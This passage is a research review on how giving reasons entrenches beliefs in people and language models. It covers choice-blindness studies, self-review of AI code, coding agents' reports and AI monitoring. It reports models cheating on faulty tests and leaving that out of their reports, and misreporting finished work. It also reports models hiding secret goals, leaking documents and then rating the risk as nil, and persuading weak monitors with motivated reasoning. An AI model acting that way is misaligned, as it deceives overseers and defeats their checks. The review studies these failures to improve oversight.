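That explanation may be too simple. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports that people who tried to explain one thing, such as how a zipper works, also lowered their ratings of how well they understood things they hadn't explained, such as how snow forms. Two of the three experiments included a comparison group that explained nothing, which helps separate this effect from people's tendency to give lower ratings the second time they use a scale. A gap in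 someone's knowledge of zippers is no evidence about their knowledge of snow, so Meyers and colleagues suggest that people generalize a feeling of ignorance from one subject to another.

People can feel they understand something less well without first trying to explain it. In *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, Zemla and Corral (2024) asked 329 students how well they understood 41 devices. Students who saw pictures of the devices with their internal parts exposed rated their understanding 4.22 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.37 for those who saw the devices whole. Zemla and Corral think that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works, and that seeing the parts makes the difference obvious.

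### Does a lower opinion of one's understanding change one's views?

People might admit that they understand a subject poorly and still keep their opinion about it. *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) tested whether explaining how a policy works changes both people's opinion of it and how well they think they understand it. Americans gave their positions on policies such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and rated how well they understood them. They then explained, step by step, how a policy would work.

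Average understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Positions also became slightly more moderate, from 1.41 to 1.28 on a scale from 0 (neutral) to 3 (most extreme). In a second experiment with 112 people, positions became more moderate among those who explained how the policy works but did not change among those who listed reasons for their position. In a third experiment, people with strong initial positions were less likely to donate a small bonus to a group on their side if they had explained how the policy works than if they had listed reasons.

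The evidence for moderation was always weak, though the contrast between mechanisms and reasons would be useful for self-correction if it held up. The average shift in the first experiment was 0.13 on a three-point scale, and the difference between the two groups in the second was barely statistically significant. FORRT's *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the work and marks both as failed.

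Crawford and Ruscio (2021) asked several samples of 300 to 400 people to explain how a policy works. As in the study by Fernbach and colleagues, explaining lowered people's ratings of their own understanding, but it did not make their positions significantly less extreme. People who justified a belief came to hold it more strongly. Fernbach and colleagues had seen this only among people who gave an evaluation of the policy as their reason.

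The second attempt, by Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024) in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong. Their positions were more extreme when they had articulated their understanding of a policy. The issues were more controversial than those in the American study, which may have contributed.

Explaining a mechanism therefore reliably lowers people's ratings of their own understanding, but there is little reason to expect it to change their beliefs. A political position can rest on values, so it may be reasonable for people to keep it after finding that they can't explain how the policy works. It is harder to justify keeping a factual answer that they can't explain, but none of these experiments tested factual answers.

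### Explanations that can fail

The firefighter study fits poorly with a simple rule that giving reasons entrenches beliefs while explaining mechanisms exposes gaps in understanding. Its students wrote causal accounts, and those who included a general principle seemed to hold on to their belief the most. The relevant difference between explaining a firefighter's success and explaining a zipper may be how easily the explanation can fail. Almost anyone can imagine a brave firefighter succeeding or a reckless one failing, and neither story is likely to expose a gap. Explaining a zipper requires saying how the slider locks the teeth, which many people can't do.

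In the policy experiments, self-rated understanding fell slightly even among people who had only listed reasons. Fernbach and colleagues traced the drop to those who couldn't think of any, which fits the earlier point that failing to make a convincing case should lower confidence.

In the Venice example, Russia's bitter winters are an easy reason to give. A harder request would be to state each city's latitude and compare them. Someone who didn't know the latitudes would get stuck, which would be a useful warning. But the warning comes only if they get stuck, and GPT-4 invented factors for a prime number instead.

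### How far the comparison with models goes

A model that grows more confident after arguing for its answer resembles the people in Koehler's review, but the cause may be different. People have reputations to protect and don't like to be wrong. *Known Unknowns* (2015) mentions a theory that people are overconfident partly to protect their self-image from failure and regret. It isn't clear that a language model has comparable motives.

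Motives can't fully explain the effect in people either. The students in the firefighter experiments answered anonymously about a subject in which they had no stake, and explaining still affected their beliefs. Those experiments are probably a better guide to models than studies of people defending a public position.

A larger difference is that people remember their explanations, while a model's can be deleted. Anderson and colleagues could tell students to disregard the case studies, but they couldn't make the students forget their own explanations. Deleting a model's reasons from the conversation removes them unless the application stores them elsewhere. Entrenchment that would last for weeks in a person could therefore end in a model when someone opens a new conversation.

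Deletion also allows a test that Koriat and colleagues could not run, because they could not stop people from silently thinking of supporting reasons. That may be why asking for a written reason had so little effect. A model that replies with a single letter may have worked out very little in support of its answer. Written reasons could therefore add more for a model than for a person, so the human result does not show that they are harmless in models.

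A model's earlier text also enters directly into the calculation of every later token. An argument affects a person only if they remember it and find it persuasive, but a sentence in a model's context could make an answer more probable merely by mentioning it. Koehler's account implies that an argument should still raise confidence with every mention of its conclusion removed. In the small vision model that Welch and colleagues tested, though, the repeated answer seems to have distorted confidence more than the argument for it did.

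## What is choice blindness, and do models show it?

An experimenter can't delete a person's explanation from their memory, but can get someone to explain a choice they never made. The reasons they give can't have led them to that choice. If the person sincerely believes those reasons, the explanation is a confabulation.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their own judgements. In one experiment, people compared four identical pairs of stockings. As Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*, they preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position. They gave reasons based on differences that did not exist.

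More striking examples came from split-brain patients, whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In a famous case, a patient's right hemisphere saw a snowy scene while his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, saw a chicken's claw. His left hand pointed to a picture of a shovel. When the researchers asked why, he said you need a shovel to clean out a chicken shed. According to *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), psychologists extended this idea to healthy people, proposing that they too may often be unaware of what led to their decisions.

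The stockings experiment can't show that any particular person was wrong, because someone might have had another reason for choosing the pair on the right. Choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's choice has changed, lets researchers test individual explanations. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presents it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work.

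### Swapped faces and reversed opinions

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick to swap people's choices. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table, and the participant picked it up and explained their choice. On 3 of the 15 trials, this photograph showed the other woman. The experimenter had hidden it behind the chosen photograph, and used a sleeve to cover the chosen one during the switch.

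Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Afterwards, the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions, revealed the trick, and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the swapped faces. Including these later claims raised the figure to at most 26%. People missed swaps between dissimilar faces as often as swaps between similar ones. Before learning of the trick, 84% of those who had noticed nothing said they would notice such a swap.

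Some of their reasons applied only to the face they had rejected, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman praised dark hair. Others applied only to the original choice, as when a participant holding a picture of a solemn woman said she had smiled. On average, people gave reasons for swapped choices that were as detailed, emotional and confident as their reasons for real ones.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. By the time participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a slip of paper carrying some of the original statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing altered versions underneath. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale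 now appeared to have agreed that they should be permitted to. Each participant discussed two reversed statements. The table compares the results with those for faces.

| What the experimenters swapped | Noticed at the time | Including suspicions reported later |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of face | 13% | At most 26% |
| Rating of a general moral principle | 33.8% | 44.4% |
| Rating of a current moral issue | 48.6% | 50.0% |

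People noticed more reversals when they held a strong opinion, but they still missed 31.4% of them when their original answer was at either end of the scale. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Wu describes a later political version of the experiment by the same group, in which the reversals shifted people's voting intentions.

### Do people notice more than they report?

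A participant might spot a swap and say nothing. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* by measuring people's pupils, which widen with surprise. In two experiments with 64 people in total, participants chose between pairs of pictures on a computer. On 8 of the 30 trials, they were then shown the picture they had rejected and asked to explain their choice. Their pupils widened after swaps whether or not they reported them, and they also failed to report some swaps they had noticed. Grassi and colleagues conclude that people detect the swaps but are reluctant to say so. Participants might think they pressed the wrong key, or feel awkward about accusing the experimenter of a trick.

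This probably explains some of the low detection rates, especially for choices that don't matter much to people. But eight swaps give people more chances to become suspicious than the two or three in earlier studies. The pupil data on unreported swaps are also thin, because only 11 people contributed to that comparison in the first experiment. And a widened pupil shows that a person reacted to the mismatch, but they may not have known what had happened.

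If people knew about a swap and defended the new choice only to be polite, their reasons were insincere and so not confabulations. Politeness alone would give them little reason to hold the swapped opinion a week later.

### Does arguing for a swapped opinion make it last?

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) ran two experiments that followed a total of 372 people for a week. Participants marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political statements, such as a proposal to return Swedish schools to national control. An experimenter then went over four of the answers with them. The app had moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale.

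One group read each statement aloud and said where they stood, while the other group also explained why. Participants could press a button to change any answer that looked wrong, and they corrected about half of the swaps. They rated the statements again a few minutes later and after about a week. The table shows how far their opinions moved towards the swapped position, in points on a 100-point scale. The figures are calculated from the study's combined estimates for both experiments.

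| What people did with the swapped answer | A few minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted it and read it aloud | 19.6 | 10.5 |
| Accepted it and explained it | 30.3 | 20.2 |
| Corrected it, without having to explain | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Corrected it, with an explanation required | 3.9 | 1.7 |

Among people who accepted a swap, those who explained it moved about 10 points further than those who didn't, and the gap was just as large after a week. This looks like good evidence of entrenchment, because both groups saw the same kind of false answer but only one had to argue for it. By contrast, Strandberg and colleagues report that the change in preference had disappeared after a week in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), a study of swapped faces.

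The comparison has a flaw, however. People who had to explain their answers corrected more of the swaps, 53.3% against 43.6% in the first experiment and 55.6% against 45.7% in the second. Explaining an answer may have given people with firm opinions another chance to notice the swap. If so, the people in that group who still accepted a swap already had weaker opinions, and might have changed them more even without explaining anything.

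Comparing all the swapped answers, whether or not people corrected them, avoids this problem. In that comparison, explaining moved opinions only about 3 points further in each experiment, and neither difference was statistically significant. If both effects are real, asking for reasons helps some people catch a false answer but moves those who miss it further towards that answer. The same could happen when a model reviews its reasons.

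Strandberg and colleagues timed how long people talked in the second experiment. Longer explanations went with larger shifts in opinion among people who corrected a swap, but not among those who accepted one. The researchers had noticed that people who corrected a swap often began arguing for the swapped position before backing out, so arguing for a position may shift someone's opinion even if they abandon the argument. But the timings included how long people took to correct the answer, and someone unsure of their opinion would probably take longer and shift more easily.

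The study suggests that people infer their attitudes partly from what they believe they have said before, and that explaining an attitude gives them more evidence for it. Kumaran and colleagues give a similar account of why Gemma was too confident in an answer it could see. But explaining an opinion to an experimenter is also a public commitment, and the choice blindness study can't separate the effect of that commitment from the effect of the reasons.

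### When people judge their own arguments as someone else's

Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, reversed the trick by presenting people's own arguments as someone else's. In the first of two experiments, 237 people answered five logic problems and wrote an argument for each answer. They then saw each problem again with an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and were allowed to change their own answer.

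On one problem, the experimenters presented the person's own answer and argument as the other participant's, and told the person they had originally given a different answer. The substituted answer was the correct one if the person had been wrong, and the most common wrong one if the person had been right. The table shows how often people who didn't notice the trick rejected their own argument.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
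|---|---|---|
| Argument for a wrong answer | 66% | 69% |
| Argument for a right answer | 41% | 43% |
| All arguments | 56% | 58% |

In the first experiment, the share of these people with the right answer rose from 41% to 62%. So they could see flaws in arguments they had written minutes before. Trouche and colleagues conclude that people judge an argument more strictly, and more accurately, when they think it is someone else's.

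The experiment made people's own arguments look like someone else's, but it also showed people who had been wrong the correct answer, labelled as their own. They may have rejected their old argument because they thought it was someone else's, because they preferred to keep the answer they thought was theirs, or because seeing the correct answer made their mistake obvious. No condition showed people the same two answers with their argument still labelled as their own. Moving a model's error into the user's message tests the effect of ownership more cleanly, because it doesn't also show the model a correct answer.

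About half the participants said afterwards that they had noticed the trick, and the researchers left them out of the main results. In the first experiment, only about a third of them could say which problem it involved, so some had probably not noticed it. People who had answered correctly were more likely to report noticing. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* offers the sceptical reading that some of the remaining participants were not paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers.

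The second experiment also tested whether writing an argument leads people to correct a mistake. Participants gave a quick, intuitive answer, then justified it and had a chance to change it. On the problem that the experimenters later tampered with, 141 of 164 people kept their answer. Participants changed 17% of wrong answers and 13% of right ones, so writing an argument did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. This resembles a model's failed self-correction, but it isn't evidence of entrenchment, because nobody reconsidered an answer without justifying it. People might have kept their answers just as often without writing an argument.

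### Swapped preferences in AI training

Developers often train language models on human preferences. Annotators compare two responses and pick the better one, and developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores new responses. Wu tested whether people doing this task would notice if the response they chose was swapped with the one they rejected.

Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of responses. For four of the pairs, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected and asked them to justify the choice. Participants pointed out only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 pointed out none.

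That does not mean that the other 91% of the justifications were confabulations. Language models classified each one by the response it seemed to describe, and Wu checked the results:

| What the justification contained | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| A statement that this was not the chosen response | 9.0% |
| Details from the response the person had originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Details from the swapped response | 21.0% |
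| Only general praise | 35.5% |

Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly defended the swapped response. One participant chose an explanation of how Lucifer came to be called the morning star, then praised the swapped response, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, as specific and accurate. A larger group described their original choice instead. They may have remembered it without noticing the swap, noticed the swap without mentioning it, or not read the new page carefully. Wu found some sign of awareness in 40% of participants, which fits the argument that people notice more than they report.

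Many participants may also have had little preference between the two responses, and so little reason to object when the page showed the one they hadn't chosen. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

To estimate how much unreliable labels could harm reward models, Wu then flipped some labels at random and trained reward models on the result. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered a small reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected responses was more sensitive, halving when about 16% of labels were flipped. For a larger reward model, the gap halved at about 33%. However, the swap experiment is weak evidence of how many labels are wrong in practice, because participants made their choices before the swap.

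### Models told that they chose the other response

Wu also ran a version of the experiment on 15 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model compared 200 pairs of responses and explained its choices. Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the response it had rejected, and asked what made that response stronger. The model's original choice and reasons stayed in the conversation.

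Nine of the models almost always objected, accepting the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of trials. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 chose response B because it steered the discussion towards practical steps, and criticized A as unhelpful and repetitive. When told that it had preferred A, the model praised A for staying focused and criticized B for a confusing tangent.

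This is choice blindness only in a loose sense, because the model's actual choice was still in its context. Participants in the face experiment would also have done better if the chosen photograph had stayed on the table. A model may also detect the mismatch and go along with it because the user asked it to argue for a particular response, so the dispute over what people notice applies to models as well.

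The test most relevant to entrenchment removed the model's reasons from its first message, leaving only the label of its choice, such as "B". Acceptance of the false statement rose significantly in four of the 15 models and fell in one. The largest reported increase was in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models objected almost every time, with or without their reasons in view.

According to the paper's abstract, removing the reasons makes blindness rise from near zero to over 50%, but this is true of DeepSeek-R1 and not of most of the models. Wu suggests that some models detect the false statement by comparing it with what they wrote earlier, while others reread the original responses. An earlier answer of just "B" is easier to overlook or treat as a mistake than a paragraph criticizing response A.

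For at least some models, then, written reasons anchor the model to the choice it actually made. This helps the model keep a good choice when a user misremembers it, but it could also make a bad choice harder to correct. Wu's results hint at this, because models accepted a false statement about which response they had chosen more often when human annotators had preferred the response it named. In those cases, accepting the statement moved the model towards the annotators' choice. Wu describes the models' original preferences in these cases as weak, but the measure used was disagreement with the annotators.

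Models usually abandoned their choice when the user openly disagreed with it. In another condition, the user correctly stated the model's choice, said that the other response was much better, and suggested that the model reconsider. The median model gave in 91.4% of the time, across 13 models (a coding error affected the test for the other two). Most of these models could tell what they had chosen and why, but still dropped it when the user disagreed. Remembering a choice is different from being committed to it, and only commitment would make a wrong answer harder to give up in an ordinary review.

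### Words placed in a model's reply

Wu's experiment changed what the user said about the model's choice. Anthropic researchers instead changed the model's own reply and asked the model whether it had meant to write that. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes these experiments, which Anthropic first released in 2025.

In one test, the experimenters inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply. In the next turn, the model called the word an accident. When they repeated the test but also added a pattern representing "bread" to the model's internal activity at a point before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Lindsey infers that the model checked its earlier internal activity to judge whether it had meant to write the word. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly.

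The second version is like swapping a person's choice and also changing their memory of what they wanted. It suggests that a model has clues beyond the text and its chat role about whether a reply is its own. The model doesn't need to keep a separate record between turns to have these clues, because processing the earlier text again reproduces the same internal activity.

Such introspection is unreliable, though. In related tests, experimenters add a concept to a model's internal activity and ask whether it notices anything unusual. According to Wu, even the best models succeeded only about 20% of the time in Anthropic's experiments. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that models detected added concepts at moderate rates with no false alarms, and traced the ability largely to the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In *Emergent Introspection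 in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models could tell that something had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept. The models tended to name a common, concrete concept that nobody had added, much as a person might notice an influence on their choice and invent an explanation for it.

This kind of check would catch planted errors better than natural ones. The planted word "bread" stands out because nothing in the model's earlier activity led to it. When a model answers "Vladivostok" by itself, its earlier activity did lead to that answer, so the check would detect no mismatch.

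## Can a model be relied on to judge its own work?

Companies increasingly use language models as agents, which edit files, run commands and send emails with little supervision. Nobody has time to check every step, so some of the checking falls to the agents themselves. A coding agent may review its own changes before they become part of a program, and an assistant may rate the risk of an action it has proposed. When the work is done, the agent writes a report, and that report may be all its user reads. (Some systems use a second model instead. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's coding tool, Codex, has one that evaluates certain commands before they run.)

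### Reviewing its own code and actions

If models favour whatever appears as their own, an agent that reviews its own work should be too lenient. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested this on ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. In one test, a model wrote a patch (a proposed code change) to fix a real software problem, then rated how correct the patch was. Sometimes it rated the patch in a fresh conversation, where the patch appeared in the user's message. Other times it rated the patch in a follow-up turn, where the patch appeared in its own earlier message, or in the same response in which it wrote the patch.

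Software tests showed which patches worked, so Khullar and colleagues could calculate an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect reviewer gets 1.

| Where the model rated its own patch | AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | 0.99 | 1 |
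| Follow-up turn | 0.92 | 8 |
| Same response | 0.89 | 11 |

The paper's text attributes these figures to Claude Sonnet 4, but the caption of the accompanying graph describes GPT-5 rating its own code.

The AUROC fell because the ratings of faulty patches rose more than those of working ones. Adding a point to every rating would have left it unchanged, because the patches would have stayed in the same order. The smaller rise for working patches may be partly a ceiling effect, since their ratings were already high. Either way, the self-review became worse at picking out the faulty patches.

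In another test, on security, the experimenters planted code comments that asked for insecure practices and kept the patches in which a model had complied. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve these patches when the patches were presented as the models' own work. (The ratio doesn't show how many they approved, since a rise from 2% to 10% and one from 15% to 75% are both fivefold.) In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Large shifts in the other direction were a fifth to a tenth as common.

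Telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect on its risk rating. In a fresh conversation, the average rating usually stayed within half a point whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. The position of the text may create the bias, while a statement about authorship can cancel it but not create it. That would reconcile this result with the experiment in which Gemma stopped favouring a visible answer once told that another model had written it.

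Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the security risk of code, and found no consistent change in its bias toward its own code. In some cases the bias weakened with longer reasoning, perhaps because the conversation then looked less like the one in which the model had written the code.

### Why fixed examples overrate a self-reviewer

Developers may not notice this leniency, because the easiest way to test a reviewer is on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated another model's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even though the patches were presented as its own. A developer who saw that score might let the agent merge any patch it rated 7 or higher. But when the agent reviewed patches it had actually written, more of the faulty ones would reach 7 than the test had indicated.

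The result was even more misleading on a fixed set of essays about ethical dilemmas, where seven of the ten models were stricter, on average, when an essay appeared as their own. But the bias does not always disappear with fixed examples. In 200 computer-use scenarios, such as phishing emails and fake technical support, models still tended to underestimate the risk of ready-made actions that appeared as their own.

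Who actually wrote the text therefore seems to matter, as well as who appears to have written it. Silver and colleagues found little sign of this in two large ordinary models, which recovered from planted errors about as often when another model had written the start of the solution as when they had written it themselves. But recovering from an error while solving a maths problem is a different task from rating a finished patch. Khullar and colleagues suggest that models somehow recognize their own output.

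The experiments varied where an action appeared and who had written it, but not whether reasons came with it. They are therefore evidence of an ownership effect, but can't show whether arguing for its patch would have made an agent judge it more leniently. The tests were also short and simple, so it isn't clear how large the ownership effect would be after hours of work on a real project.

### Naming a bias without correcting it

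A model that reviews leniently would be less of a problem if it could identify where its judgement tends to go wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* gives a reason to doubt that it can. Three students aged 17, 28 and 45 had answered an exam question about happiness, and six models had to match each answer to its writer's age and gender. The 17-year-old wrote formally, while the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets. In most versions of the task, the experimenter then revealed who had written each answer and asked the model to explain its choices.

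| Model | Correct matches | Average confidence | Explanations that mentioned stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

Guessing would give 33% accuracy. DeepSeek V4 most readily named its own bias. It was also the least accurate and most confident model, though by narrow margins. GPT-4o was about as inaccurate and confident but almost never mentioned stereotypes, so the results suggest that whether a model names its bias is a poor guide to its accuracy. DeepSeek also had far more mistakes to explain than Claude.

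The study used only three short texts and had a single author, who counted a word stem without judging what each explanation meant. DeepSeek opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user, so its self-criticism may partly reflect tone. Its diagnosis could still be correct, but DeepSeek gave it only after learning the answers and, because each session was separate, never had a chance to apply it.

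Models' explanations of their own motives are also unreliable. *Why did my model do that* describes tests of when a model reports wrongdoing. In its explanations, the model endorsed many motives at once. Changing the scenario was more informative. With the same content, the model sent a report in 88% of cases when the recipient was the company's board and in 11% when the recipients were the company's landlords. A purely ethical motive would not explain this difference.

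### What agents say when the work is done

Agents' reports leave out most of what the agents did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. The agents' reports mentioned about one action in eleven, and a reader who had only the report could recover about a fifth of the log. A summary should leave things out, but these reports covered the same amount whether or not the developer later had to correct the work, so low coverage did not indicate that the work needed correcting.

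The study also compared each report with the plan the agent had stated at the start. Reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the work itself, but they leaned further towards the plan as the work departed from it. Developers may therefore have been least likely to read about a change of course when the change was large.

Whether an agent admits a known fault can depend on whether anyone asks. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models programming tasks with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The models sometimes cheated by writing code to fit the test. When asked for a final report on what they had changed, why, and anything the user should know, they admitted it in all 55 cases. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of their 52 cases. They mostly wrote no visible text, so their silence looks more like a result of the format than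 an attempt to hide something. Because the request invited disclosure, an ordinary report might reveal less.

Other models disclose less. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) used similar tasks in which every agent had to submit a report. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had cheated in some of Ghosh's tests but never cheated on these tasks, and they told the user about the faulty test in 238 of 240 attempts. The table shows what the other five models did when they cheated.

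| Model | Cases of cheating | Reasoning recognized the conflict | Report explained it clearly | Report mentioned it at least partly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 88% | 18% | 61% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 99% | 36% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 100% | 29% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 100% | 0% | 14% |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 100% | 84% | 100% |

The first three models explained the conflict clearly in 27% of their cases. The planned part of the study covered these three and the two Claude models, and Ozer and Nti added Gemini and Kimi afterwards. Some of the partial admissions described the odd code in neutral phrases such as "compatibility value", without stating that it breaks the specification. Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and classified the reports, and a label counted only if both agreed. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore helped judge its own reports, though the transcripts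 did not name the model that had written each one.

In nearly all of these cases, the model had identified the problem in its reasoning before it wrote its report but did not disclose it. Entrenchment would be a different failure, in which a model reviews faulty work and concludes that it is sound, as even an honest model could.

Agents sometimes back down from a false report when a user challenges it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines cases in which someone disputed an agent's claim and the agent conceded that it was inaccurate or unsupported. But models also abandon right answers when merely asked whether they are sure, so a concession needs checking as much as the original claim does.

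### Training models to admit faults

In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to make such admissions routinely, in a separate confession after the main answer. The reward for the confession depended on its honesty, not on how well the model had done the task, so admitting a fault did not reduce the reward. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews this work and reports that the confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour. It also cautions that the training changes the weights the model uses for ordinary work, which could in theory make the model worse at its tasks.

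Khullar and colleagues found that models were too lenient in follow-up reviews, and a confession is a kind of follow-up review. It would therefore be useful to compare a model's confessions with its verdicts on the same work in a fresh conversation.

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) found that a small amount of training in admitting factual mistakes can make a model more honest about much more serious matters. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges. In half, the model gave a wrong answer to a school-level question and admitted it when asked, and in the other half it gave a right answer and confirmed it.

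The experimenters then gave the model long tasks with a secret goal, such as booking flights only with one expensive airline, and told it to keep the goal confidential. When they questioned it afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret goal, while the trained model nearly always admitted it. When the trained model had no secret goal, it confessed to one at most 1% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of secret goals found with the share of confessions that were true, was 0.98, compared with 0 for the original model. The questioning also recovered between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task.

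The questions worked best when the first one offered a few fixed answers and the later ones were more open, because the model then stayed consistent with its first admission and added to it. This tendency toward consistency with earlier text can support an honest report as well as a false one. But when the experimenters inserted an admission into an earlier turn of the original GPT-4.1, its later answers revealed nothing more.

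This training made the model more likely to report information it already had. The secret goal was written in its instructions, so it only had to repeat something in its context. The training may not help a model notice a factual mistake, such as wrongly judging that Vladivostok is further north, because the model isn't concealing a correct answer. The trained model also pursued its secret goals about as successfully as before.

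Recent system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model and its safety tests, also report progress. OpenAI measured how often models misrepresented their work on coding tasks chosen to provoke this behavior. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to say so ten times as often as Astra. These are large improvements, but the ratios don't show how often Astra still misreports its work.

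Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it has finished a task. But Mythos 5.1 is also less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more often follows instructions to state something false when the harm seems low. An older Claude model scored the audit behind the first finding, so that evidence depends partly on one Anthropic model judging another. Anthropic also reports that earlier monitoring of Claude Opus 5 found a surprising number of cases in which that model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

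### Do a model's reasons mislead its readers?

A second model could review the work, but it may find the first model's reasons persuasive. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) tested this by training a small model, Llama 3 8B, to prefer one kind of choice, such as a smaller payoff now over a larger one later. They then gave it written rules that required the opposite. As training went on, the model broke the rules more often and wrote more reasoning to justify breaking them.

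Howe and Carroll call this motivated reasoning, in which the reasoner works towards a conclusion it already favours, stressing the points that support it and playing down the rest. Their main prompt encouraged this by having the model say which answer it thought was correct before working through the rules. When they told the model just to follow the rules, it broke them less often, but motivated reasoning still usually increased during training.

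The original Llama 3 8B then acted as a monitor, judging whether each answer followed the rules, once with the reasoning and once without. The entrenchment measure *E* uses a similar comparison, but there the model reviews its own answer and judges whether it is true. The monitor sometimes correctly objected to an answer alone but approved it when it also saw the reasoning. The number of such cases grew during training in all five versions of the experiment.

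The reasons clearly changed some of the monitor's verdicts, but the growing count is hard to interpret. A model that breaks the rules more often gives its monitor more chances to be misled, even if its reasoning is no more persuasive. The count also leaves out violations that the monitor caught only because it read the reasoning, so we can't tell from the count whether the reasoning did more harm than good.

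A stronger monitor was much harder to mislead. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, itself a fairly small model, wrongly changed its verdict in at most two of about 60 cases. In one of them, the rules called for the greatest long-term benefit, but the monitor accepted the other model's choice of the immediate payoff, which that model had justified by saying "I may not even need it in a year". Howe and Carroll point out that developers often use small, cheap models as monitors, and that a small monitor convinced by an excuse is unlikely to pass the case on to a larger one.

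This kind of reasoning can mislead a monitor, just as it can mislead a model reviewing its own work, even if it accurately records how the model reached its decision. Model judges can also respond to style. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* notes that some rely on signals such as confident closing language.

Still, monitors often work better when they can read a model's reasoning. Ghosh cites work by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor caught 95% of two kinds of cheating in programming tasks when it could read the model's chain of thought and 60% when it could see only the model's actions and outputs. That advantage may be shrinking. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write anything incriminating in its chain of thought.

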